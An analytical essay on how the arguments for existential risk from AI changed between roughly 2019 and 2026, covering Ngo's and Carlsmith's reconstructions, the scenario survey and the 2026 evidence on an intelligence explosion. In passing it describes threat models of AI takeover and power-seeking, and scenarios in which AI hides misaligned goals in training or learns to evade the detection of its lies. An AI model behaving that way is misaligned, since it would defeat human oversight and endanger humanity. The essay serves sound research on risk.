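Leaving most of these out was reasonable for authors concerned with permanent harm to humanity, but some of what they left out is relevant to such harm. Garfinkel's slides used a predictive policing system with unfair results as an example of misalignment, and Critch and Krueger argued that today's problems of fairness and accountability could become matters of survival as AI grows more powerful. The critics had also thought about who controls AI and who loses out to it. Those questions are central to coups and gradual disempowerment, two of the subjects the inventories covered least well.

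In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for social scientists and historians to join the discussion, because these researchers study how wars, segregation and climate change can happen without anyone intending them. Most of the people who made the lists came from computer science, philosophy and the effective altruism movement.

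## Whether the arguments really shifted, and what that would show

The people who wrote the inventories also gave much of the testimony that the arguments for AI risk had changed. They relied mainly on memory and impressions, and their recollections did not always agree when they compared them.

### Four changes and three explanations

The dispute began in the comments on Ngo's post of January 2019. Ngo had treated the field's changing reasons as a warning sign, and Wei Dai thought this was unfair to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others who had been involved from the start, since many of the supposedly new arguments had appeared in their early discussions. Ngo apologised, explained that he was trying to judge the field as a whole, and listed four changes over the previous decade:

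1. Researchers worried much more about target loading and inner misalignment.
2. They talked less about AI improving itself and more about what would happen as developers used more hardware. More of them also expected a slow takeoff.
3. They considered the prosaic alignment problem more important, and easier to make progress on.
4. They had seriously criticised the argument that a rational AI would pursue a long-term goal without limit.

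Ngo, still a newcomer, said he might be wrong about these changes. He suggested three explanations. The old arguments might have attracted new people who then disagreed with them and developed their own. Some of the early proponents might have changed their minds. Or only the emphasis might have changed, because the early proponents had stressed some of their beliefs more than others or had bad luck with their readers. Ngo would have been surprised if any one of these explained most of the change.

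### Newcomers, converts and changes of emphasis

Dai's evidence supports a change of emphasis, at least for some of the arguments. Early writers had wanted a singleton, a single agent or government in control of the whole world. They thought an intelligence explosion was likely to produce one, but some, including Dai, also feared that competition among many powerful AIs might lead to unavoidably bad outcomes. This fear is close to Ngo's prosaic alignment problem. Yudkowsky had also worried about human fallibility. He proposed that an AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, instead of what they want now. Dai thought people had never written up these concerns as clearly as the argument about maximisers.

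Another commenter suggested that the emphasis might have changed because successes in narrow AI had made it more plausible that an AI would need only a few separate mental abilities to take over the world. Developers could build five such abilities directly, but they probably could not build 500, so if an AI needed that many, the argument would require one that could do most of the work of improving itself. On this account, people stopped talking about an intelligence explosion because they no longer needed one to explain the danger, and they had no reason to worry less.

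The criticism of utility maximisation is harder to explain this way, because Shah and Shlegeris had both believed the argument and later rejected it. Dai also agreed that the four changes Ngo described were real and not entirely a matter of emphasis.

In July 2020, answering questions about his interview, Garfinkel described a much broader change of mind among effective altruists concerned with the long-term future. He recalled that a few years earlier they had thought AGI would probably come soon and suddenly. People had even wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning would take too long to be useful. Since then, he thought, they had become less confident in both predictions, less gloomy, and worried about a wider range of dangers. He acknowledged that he might be exaggerating.

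A colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute mostly did not recognise this history. According to the colleague, the main positions were already visible in mid-2016, and by the summer of 2017, months before Christiano published his essay on takeoff speeds, staff at important organisations were saying that something else had replaced Bostrom and Yudkowsky's picture. Most people the colleague could think of who had a considered view in 2017 still held roughly the same one in 2020. The colleague singled out one change of mind for its consequences, that of Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had come to take AI risk *more* seriously in 2016.

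The colleague thought that younger researchers with a background in machine learning had joined the field and become prominent, and that they tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI. Shah pointed out that he, Christiano and Gleave had all started in other areas of computer science, and he suspected that they had moved to machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. So newcomers probably changed the balance of opinion, but their training does not fully explain their views.

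A commenter on Adamczewski's essay offered a fourth explanation, that the membership of the AI safety community had changed. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main risk was bad people using AI, but they were less a part of the community then than by 2019. If so, the community's arguments could change without anyone changing their mind. The commenter also noted that early and recent concerns do not divide neatly into those about sudden growth and those about gradual growth. Early writers asked whether an AI would keep its values as it modified itself, which is a problem at any speed. The more recent worry about arms races depends on people expecting sudden growth to reward whoever moves first.

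Researchers have since measured one later change directly. *From paperclips to bombs* used a text classifier to track two ways of talking about AI risk on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate took place. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, discussion moved from abstract dangers such as unaligned superintelligence towards misuse of existing systems. A count of topics cannot show whether people had stopped believing the older arguments or were just writing about a new product.

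### Refining the old arguments or replacing them

In January 2020 the same question came up in a discussion of an essay by the economist Philip Trammell on how much weight to give to agreement among people who know the arguments for AI risk well. People usually stop reading if the first few arguments for a claim don't convince them, and carry on if they do. After a few rounds of this, most of those who know the arguments in depth will believe the claim, even if it is false.

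Matthew Barnett, who spent much of his time reading and writing about AI risk, replied that he had studied the arguments and was still sceptical of the main ones. He thought researchers had become more optimistic since *Superintelligence*, partly because the arguments had shifted. If the old arguments had been sound, he reasoned, researchers would have refined them, but many of the current ones seemed very new. Daniel Filan suspected that much of the change came from different people writing. Barnett thought the change was still evidence against the old arguments, because new writers would have repeated any they found convincing.

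Ofer, who later questioned Garfinkel about Facebook's news feed, disagreed. Writing about a problem that Bostrom left out does not show that anything in his book is wrong.

Barnett and Ofer disagreed about whether inner misalignment was a new argument. Barnett called it a refinement, because it divides the old problem of giving an AI the right goal into choosing the right training objective and making sure that the system adopts it. Ofer called it a separate problem, because a failure in either part could cause a disaster even if people solved the other. Barnett's example of a really new argument was Christiano's "going out with a whimper", which Barnett could not fit into Bostrom's account.

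The classic argument depends on AIs having the wrong goals. Inner misalignment gives another reason to expect that, so it strengthens the argument. Christiano describes a bad outcome without a sudden takeover. His story makes the overall concern more plausible, but it doesn't repair the case for a single system taking control.

Barnett and Ofer also disagreed about what the old argument was. Ofer did not recall *Superintelligence* relying on a discontinuity, only on very fast progress once AI could do anything humans can. Barnett answered that Bostrom had devoted one chapter to a world with several competing powers and the rest of the book to a world with one winner, and that Bostrom thought people had to solve the problem in advance because he expected one winner. Anyone who shares Ofer's reading will see less of a shift when researchers stop predicting a discontinuity.

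Other commenters questioned whether changes in research show changes in belief. One thought researchers had stopped working on some of Bostrom's problems partly because they now had jobs at well-funded organisations that wanted tangible progress. Another defended the abandoned ideas, arguing that researchers may have had to work with utility functions for a while before they could see what was wrong with them.

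### What a change of reasons proves

Garfinkel used the term "justification drift" for a shift in the arguments for AI risk. Ngo thought it would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety if newcomers had rejected the original arguments or early proponents had changed their minds.

Dai replied that some of this would happen even in an important field, so it should count against the field only if there was more of it than one would expect if the field were important, and he didn't think there had been. Ngo answered that the expected amount is "not a special point". He had discovered more changes than he had known about, so his opinion of the original arguments might fall from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", and his confidence in the field would fall slightly too. Dai then realised that they had partly misunderstood each other, and agreed that someone who finds more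 changed minds than they had assumed should become less confident.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what the answer depends on. It requires the probability of a shift if the concern about AI is sound and the probability of a shift if it is not. Suppose that someone is 50% confident that the concern is sound, and gives a shift a probability of 0.6 if it is and 0.9 if it isn't. After learning of the shift, their confidence should be:

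(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 40%

This person expected a shift even if the concern was sound, but should still become less confident, because a shift was more likely if the concern was unsound. Dai's original test was therefore too lenient. But Ngo's surprise at finding more changes than he had expected isn't enough to count against the concern, because a large number of changes might be equally likely whether or not the concern is sound. On the same figures, confidence should have risen to 80% (0.20 ÷ 0.25) if the arguments had stayed the same. Anyone who would have treated stable arguments as evidence for the concern has to treat a shift as evidence against it.

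If the arguments would have changed just as much whether or not AI was dangerous, the shift is not evidence either way. Several plausible causes would have had the same effect in both cases: the field grew, deep learning replaced older methods, researchers specialised, and people who had always worried about misuse began to count as members of the field.

Trammell's point about who stays in a debate also suggests that arguments can seem to shift partly because people who stop worrying leave. Suppose the classic argument brings 100 people into the field and 60 of them later reject it. Of those, 20 find another reason to worry about AI and 40 leave. Everyone who remains still thinks AI is dangerous, and a third of them have a new reason. From outside, this looks just like justification drift, even if nobody went looking for an argument to protect a belief. The same thing could easily happen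 whether the concern is true or false, although more people would presumably stay if the new reasons were good.

Drift is more suspicious when people lose a reason and remain just as confident. By this standard the evidence is somewhat reassuring, because Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk had fallen roughly tenfold and he remembered the community becoming less gloomy. The timing puzzled him, though. People could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress more than a decade earlier, and a few had. Machine learning had largely overtaken older approaches to AI before *Superintelligence* came out. He reasoned that if so little of the evidence was new, either the community's earlier views or its later ones must have been a mistake.

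Garfinkel suspected that people had deferred to one another too much. His colleague, who disagreed with him about the history, also remembered such deference. People around the colleague had once worried because "people at OpenAI" expected AGI soon, though it was unclear who these people were or how soon they meant. Such deference is a reason to trust the community's judgement less, and this applies equally to its earlier alarm and its later optimism.

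A shift is also stronger evidence about the old arguments than about the danger as a whole. Barnett doubted most of the usual sources of AI risk, but he expected competition and gradual changes in values to destroy much of what he cared about in the long-term future. When Dai asked whether he had considered the whole list of sources, Barnett regretted having called himself an optimist. Someone who has already lowered their estimate of the danger because they found the objections to a sudden takeoff convincing would also be double counting if they lowered it again just because other people agreed.

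The number of arguments later became a practical problem for Barnett. In 2025 he was working at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and critics were telling him and his colleagues that this would destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that "there is no standard argument to respond to". Anyone trying to answer the field would have this problem whether it had several good arguments or kept replacing bad ones.

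### The return of the intelligence explosion

Researchers later regained interest in self-improving AI. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for the research organisation Forethought, examined the possibility of a "software-only intelligence explosion". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes this as AI's improvements to AI software becoming self-sustaining, so that abilities grow rapidly even without more computer chips.

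In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over 2027. They later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Automating coding may not be enough to cause an explosion, because AI research also requires experiments, which take time and hardware. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* quotes a claim from *AI 2027* that progress would hit "sharply diminishing returns" unless AI also became better at choosing experiments, a skill researchers call research taste. If better taste lets a researcher reach the same result with half the computing time, it helps as much as doubling the computer's speed.

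Jaffe and Sherburn measured part of this skill in October 2026. They gave AI models and 24 human experts open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. On average, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

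The AI Futures Project had meanwhile been comparing its *AI 2027* scenario with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) nevertheless brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

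The biggest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given only a 50% chance that AI could replace the best researchers before 2029.

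Their main reason was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their own most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%.

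In 2018, AI Impacts asked for a special reason to expect this feedback loop to take over the world. METR's estimate is evidence that the loop is already working at one company, and fast enough to surprise people who were looking for it. An intelligence explosion, though, would require AI to keep speeding up its own improvement as the remaining problems get harder.

The estimate itself is also open to doubt. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Lorica still thought the finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious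 bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The research-taste results have similar limits. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, reliable scoring. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks this could have been chance. Models were reaching good results much faster, but the quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, showed no acceleration and doubled only every 14.6 months.

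None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a major component that was new to the research literature. This matters if an intelligence explosion requires original ideas, but it does not distinguish the models from the human experts they competed against, whose submissions contained no such component either.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested whether AI can choose what to work on, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not attempt. Zhong and colleagues gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. An AI scores well on this test by anticipating what human researchers will do, so one with better ideas than theirs could score badly.

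Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that if research taste in real AI development is improving as fast as it did on their tasks, the chance that improving taste alone could sustain an explosion would rise from 51% to 88% in the AI Futures Project's model. The model's median date for superintelligence would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

### One system or a whole industry

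The evidence from 2026 is mostly about fast growth, but the classic argument also requires one system to get far ahead of the others. AI can speed up research across the whole industry without that happening.

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when AI starts to speed up research. If AI doubles the leader's pace and leaves the rival's unchanged, then after a year the leader has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the rival 12, so the lead has grown to 18 months' worth. If AI doubles both companies' pace, the lead is still six months' worth, but the rival can cover it in three months. The outcome depends on how well companies keep their methods and best models to themselves. Lifland and colleagues thought that if a company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China would probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model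 itself.

Barnett had described in 2020 how one situation could turn into the other. People have used technology to build better technology for thousands of years, and he regarded self-improving AI as a very local form of the same process. More of the improvement might gradually happen inside a single system, and he expected people to see warning signs as it did. Another commenter asked what would happen after the warnings, and whether the world would really agree to stop.

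Faster growth revives part of the classic argument even without a single winner, because it leaves less time for trial and error. If AI research goes from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, people will have little chance to learn from accidents.

Some researchers still defend the old picture of a sudden takeoff. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes wrote that he was much closer to it than most of his colleagues were, and that some of them now treated it as a joke. He estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance thought large language models were on a smooth path to superintelligence. Byrnes did not expect these models to reach superintelligence at all, and this was the main reason his predictions differed. His estimate is informal, but it suggests that most of the field had not gone back to expecting a sudden leap by one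 system, even as interest in explosive growth returned.

One commenter gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 advanced AI chips would take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. These doubts did not depend on language models reaching superintelligence. Like Christiano, the commenter expected a worse version of such a system to come first, and thought the first system to reach a given level would probably need a lot of computing power. Another reader agreed that a new kind of AI would probably start out poor and improve continually, but expected it to take off somewhat faster than language models.

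The first commenter also thought that the huge investment in AI was evidence against the sudden version, because Yudkowsky had not expected earlier systems to have large economic effects. The commenter judged this evidence to be about twice as likely if takeoff is gradual as if it is sudden. By Bayes' rule, this should lower 50% confidence in a sudden takeoff to about 33%, but 95% confidence only to about 90%. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI, measurements of how fast companies are improving today's language models are weak evidence about how suddenly it will arrive.

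## How later statements of the case used the inventories

While researchers disagreed about how much the arguments had changed, some were restating the case for AI risk. Richard Ngo and Joe Carlsmith each built a single core argument. Others kept the arguments separate and tried to find out which were most plausible.

Most of these people knew one another, so a resemblance between two works is weak evidence of who influenced whom. An inventory's influence on a later work counts as documented if the later writer cited the inventory, linked to it or acknowledged a debt to it. It counts as likely if the circumstances suggest it but nobody stated it, and as unproven if the two works only cover similar ground.

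### Ngo's second species argument

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) complained that early arguments for AI risk were less relevant to modern machine learning and that later ones were "scattered and brief". Garfinkel had made much the same complaints. Ngo had cited Garfinkel's 2018 talk in his own list, so Garfinkel probably influenced him, though Ngo had read enough of these arguments that he could have reached the same view by himself.

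Ngo had planned only to summarise other people's arguments, but the report grew to about 15,000 words and came to represent his own views. It defends the second species argument in four premises, which take over much of his 2019 list:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans. The strong version of his old sixth argument, which compared AGI to a new species, started from this idea.
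2. These AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals. This replaces the claim in his first argument that a superintelligence will maximise a utility function.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want. This covers the target loading problem and the difficulty of specifying human values.
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future. They might do so suddenly, as in his first argument, or gradually, as in his third.

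Ngo's later note on the list documents the merger, although matching the premises to particular items requires interpretation. He claimed only that there was a significant chance of all four premises coming true without a concerted effort to prevent it.

In the report's conclusion, Ngo turned the second premise into a prediction about training. He argued that many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and that some of the resulting goals will grow in scope when a system encounters new situations. The report also changed how he described misalignment, by treating a training objective as a tool for shaping a system's motives rather than a description of what people want.

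Ngo was most confident in the first premise, followed by the fourth, the third and the second, in each case assuming that the earlier premises were true. He admitted that his reasoning about AI goals might treat AIs too much like people. But he thought that human success took a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as intelligence, and that predicting what AIs will do therefore requires asking what will motivate them.

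His least certain premise was therefore the one that the merged arguments most depend on.

Ngo left misuse and harmful changes to the structure of society, such as a shift in cybersecurity that favours attackers, out of his merged argument, which he did not present as a complete account of AI risk. He counted Christiano's "going out with a whimper" among the structural changes, so the merger separated Christiano's two stories. He gave structural arguments little credence until somebody had explored them more thoroughly, though a lack of research is a better reason to be unsure about these dangers than to think them small.

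Ngo also distinguished how likely the argument was to be right from how seriously people should take it. He borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which humanity receives a message that aliens will land within a century. People might doubt the message, or doubt that the aliens are hostile, and still have good reason to prepare. Ngo warned against using this to defend AI safety work however small the probability. If the probability were far below 1%, he thought, the field's basic concepts were probably confused, and researchers would have to sort them out before they could make AI safer.

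### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, published a longer reconstruction, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in April 2021. He thought Ngo's report was probably the existing analysis most similar to his own. He was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power (such as science or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

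His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises before it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Chance that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
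| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith stressed that the 5% was unstable. When he put in low and high estimates for each premise, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

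The argument drops three assumptions of the classic one. It assumes that an AI plans, but not that it maximises a utility function. It doesn't require a system to improve itself repeatedly. It also doesn't require a single dominant system, because many misaligned systems could compete and still leave humans powerless. Carlsmith pointed out that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single person or institution rules the world.

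Carlsmith also separated five ideas that people often conflate under the term "takeoff". Growth in AI ability might be very fast, break with past trends, leave one group far ahead, be driven by AI's own contributions to research, or come from a single system rewriting itself. Growth could be fast while still following earlier trends and leaving nobody far ahead. Carlsmith thought any of the five could make matters worse, but he assumed none of them.

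Dropping these assumptions made other parts of the argument harder to defend. In Carlsmith's story, people may have many chances to correct their mistake, rather than almost none as in the classic story, so he had to explain why they would use dangerous systems and then fail to fix them. Adamczewski had asked Christiano and Grace much the same question.

Carlsmith credited Garfinkel with the example of a cleaning robot that might kill the family cat. He agreed that if engineers could not give such robots the right goals, companies would probably sell few of them and few cats would die. He was more worried about systems that behave well enough to be useful. A company might misjudge how such a system would act outside its tests, or use it despite the risk because a rival was about to do the same.

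He also quoted Garfinkel's argument that, if progress is gradual, people will notice the problem before it becomes catastrophic. Carlsmith called relying on this overoptimistic, for three reasons:

- Noticing a problem is different from solving it. Engineers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect.
- More capable systems will be better at predicting which bad behaviour people will catch. Warnings could become rarer even if the systems are no safer, and people might conclude that they had fixed the problem.
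- Some people will carry on regardless. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments have discussed it at a high level since the late 1960s, but emissions have continued.

Carlsmith also gave evidence on the other side. He noted that people have largely avoided human cloning, and he thought that in 1950 he would have predicted more use of nuclear weapons than there has been. He gave a 60% chance that AI failures costing over a trillion dollars would not disempower humanity.

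Carlsmith's references include Adamczewski's essay, Garfinkel's talk and interview, and Ngo's list and report. He also thanked Garfinkel, Ngo, Grace and Shah for their input. The references do not include Wei Dai's list or Cottier and Shah's map. A comment on the report linked to Dai's list in June 2021, after Carlsmith had published the report, so any influence from the list is unproven.

### The footnote about shifting arguments

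In a footnote, Carlsmith cited Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo as having suggested that the arguments had "shifted" or "drifted", and mentioned that Ngo's views had since changed. He saw some of this shift himself. But for him and various people he knew, the basic argument had been "pretty constant": advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were problematic, they might have reason to disempower humans. He did not consider a sudden or concentrated takeoff essential to this argument.

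Carlsmith and Adamczewski can both be right, because they were describing different levels of the argument. The concern Carlsmith summarised appears in both Bostrom's book and Christiano's second story. Adamczewski asked which premises support the conclusion that the result would be a catastrophe, and Carlsmith's report shows how much those premises had changed. It devotes long chapters to why people would use misaligned systems and whether they could correct them, questions that matter much less if one system takes over within days.

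The testimony in the footnote also comes from people who remained worried. Carlsmith acknowledged elsewhere in the report that the people he talked to most about these issues were "heavily selected for being concerned about them", and that he was too.

### What the multiplication leaves out

Multiplying six probabilities can introduce errors. People may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones too little probability. They may also be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, so each added premise lowers the total. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions.

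The product is also a lower bound, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some premises were false. A system might escape from a laboratory even if no one found it attractive to use. And the estimate excludes misuse.

The first premise now looks much more likely than it did in 2021. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026 should put it close to 100%, which would raise Carlsmith's total from 5% to about 8% if his other figures stayed the same. His estimate for the third premise should probably rise too, since he gave it only 40% partly because researchers might have 50 years to work on the problem.

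### A survey of the separate scenarios

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett kept the arguments separate and asked researchers to weigh them. They referred to Garfinkel, Ngo and Adamczewski to explain why a survey was needed. Critics had challenged the original scenarios, and people had proposed alternatives mostly in blog posts, so it was no longer clear which scenarios experts believed.

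In August 2020 they sent the survey to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of these scenarios was to have been responsible:

- A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world, as in *Superintelligence*.
- Many AIs learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's second story.
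- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future, as in his first story.
- AI makes a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

There was also an option for other scenarios. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Respondents disagreed a great deal despite these similar medians. Each scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios no more than 10% each. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

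The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the first three scenarios, in which misaligned AI takes control or people lose influence to it. That is more than the sum of the three medians, because the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians. For example, if three people each put 100% on a different scenario, the median for every scenario is zero, but each person's total is 100%.

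The "other" option had the highest median. It was the survey's nearest equivalent to "something we haven't thought of", an entry that a reader had proposed for Dai's list. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in public. Researchers evidently had more reasons for concern than they had written down, as Garfinkel had suspected.

The survey also gave better evidence of how views had changed than individual recollections did. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field, so newcomers with different views cannot explain the whole shift. But Clarke, Carlier and Schuett noted that respondents might have come to expect some other catastrophe first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible. The survey also could not include people who had stopped worrying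 and left the field.

Respondents may also have interpreted the question differently. The survey counted any catastrophe that people could have avoided by handling AI differently. A nuclear war in 2050 would qualify if people had failed to build an aligned AI that could have prevented it. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases. A reader objected that too much AI and too little AI call for opposite remedies. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett accepted that the instructions should have been clearer, and advised caution about the results.

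### A bigger map

In 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) began publishing a much larger version of Cottier and Shah's map. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), states that it builds on the earlier map, and Cottier worked on both.

The model starts with analogies and general beliefs about AI, then covers how AI might reach human-level ability and how quickly it might improve afterwards. Separate parts cover learned goals, the effects of safety research and how people could lose control. The team built the model in software that can attach a probability to each box. For example, a reader who thinks AI is unlikely to behave like an agent should also think it less likely to redesign itself, which lowers the probability of a very fast takeoff.

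A model of this kind can handle the overlap that makes the risks on Dai's list hard to add up. If two routes to disaster depend on the same premise, lowering the probability of that premise makes both less likely. But the model can require many judgements. A box that depends on three yes-or-no questions needs a probability for each of eight combinations of answers, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024, unless the modellers simplify. The team planned to collect estimates from experts, but the 2022 report describes only an initial implementation.

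Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to reduce this work with a system that extracts probabilistic models from ordinary text. The system is called AMTAIR, so it probably drew on MTAIR, and through MTAIR on the map. Meyer thought that technical, policy and strategy researchers were using incompatible frameworks, and that a common format might help them see where they disagree. A common format would not make the estimates any better than the texts they came from.

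### DeepMind's search for agreement

In November 2022, members of DeepMind's AGI safety team published *Clarifying AI X-risk*, which reviewed existing accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It sorted these accounts by technical cause and by the events that follow.

One cause is specification gaming (roughly, outer misalignment), in which the training feedback rewards the wrong behaviour. The other is goal misgeneralisation (roughly, inner misalignment), in which the system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Either can lead to catastrophe through a system that seeks power, or through complicated interactions among many systems that people rely on and cannot easily stop.

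Five accounts, by Ngo, Carlsmith, Shah, Cotra and Christiano (his second story), fell into the same category. All involved both technical causes and ended with a misaligned system seeking power. The team concluded that alignment researchers might agree more than their disputes suggested, although the researchers still disagreed about how hard the problem was and what would count as solving it.

The team then asked its members which scenario they would consider most likely if misaligned AI had caused a catastrophe. They settled on one in which developers scale up existing deep learning methods and fine-tune the system with human feedback. The system learns to choose plans by their results, but judges those results by the wrong goal. It hides this during training, and the people in charge respond inadequately to earlier warnings. Their answer does not address how likely such a catastrophe is.

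Part of the agreement came from the choice of material. The team had concentrated on popular accounts in which disaster has a mainly technical cause, which excluded misuse and war, and it had not analysed interactions among many systems in much depth. The accounts also influenced one another, since Carlsmith cited both Ngo and Christiano. The review refers readers elsewhere for other routes to disaster, with a link to Dai's list, but it uses the list more to show what it leaves out than as a source for its contents.

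A later comment under the review still endorsed its categories and main scenario, but the commenter was unsure whether large language models would become goal-directed enough to deceive people in the way the scenario requires. Ngo had been least confident in the same premise.

### One core argument or many

Merging the arguments made them easier to examine. A critic of Carlsmith can say which premise is wrong and calculate how much that changes his total, a calculation that Dai's list doesn't allow. For example, if the chance of strong incentives to build planning systems is 40% instead of 80%, Carlsmith's total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%.

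The merged arguments cover less than a list does, though, and readers can easily mistake an estimate for one argument for an estimate of all AI risk. The median respondent to the 2020 survey placed only half of the probability on the three scenarios involving misaligned AI. If Carlsmith's 5% covered exactly that half, the total risk would be about 10%. This is only illustrative, because the figures come from different people and the categories do not quite match, but it shows how much of the risk a sound core argument could leave out.

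A list of risks is more useful than a common argument for deciding what to do, because different dangers need different defences. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025), writing for Google DeepMind, distinguished four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse can happen even if the AI doesn't have the wrong goals. To prevent it, they proposed identifying dangerous abilities early and using security, access restrictions and monitoring to keep them from people who might exploit them. The company's researchers had looked for a common argument in 2022 to understand misalignment, but they separated the risks again when they planned how to prevent harm.

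Allan Dafoe, who had helped introduce the structural perspective in 2019, contributed to the 2025 work, so he probably influenced its fourth category. There is no proof that the work drew on the inventories themselves. There is also no proof that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) drew on them. That paper keeps six catastrophic risks separate and models a pathway to each, and its references include Turchin's classification and other academic taxonomies of AI risk.

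Philosophers seem to have encountered the inventories mostly through other people's work. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* calls for rigorous studies of particular AI threats, including studies that argue against them. Its examples of earlier work include Bostrom's book, Carlsmith's argument and a later paper by Ngo and others, but none of the inventories.

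In his April 2025 essay, Michael Nielsen also looks for a single underlying danger, but he chooses the power that superintelligence would give people. This makes misuse, which Ngo and Carlsmith had left out, central to the argument. His choice also changes what counts as progress. For Carlsmith, an easy and reliable way to align AI would remove most of the danger he described. Nielsen argues that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds up the development of catastrophic abilities, because an AI that reliably does what people want is also more useful to anyone who wants to do harm.
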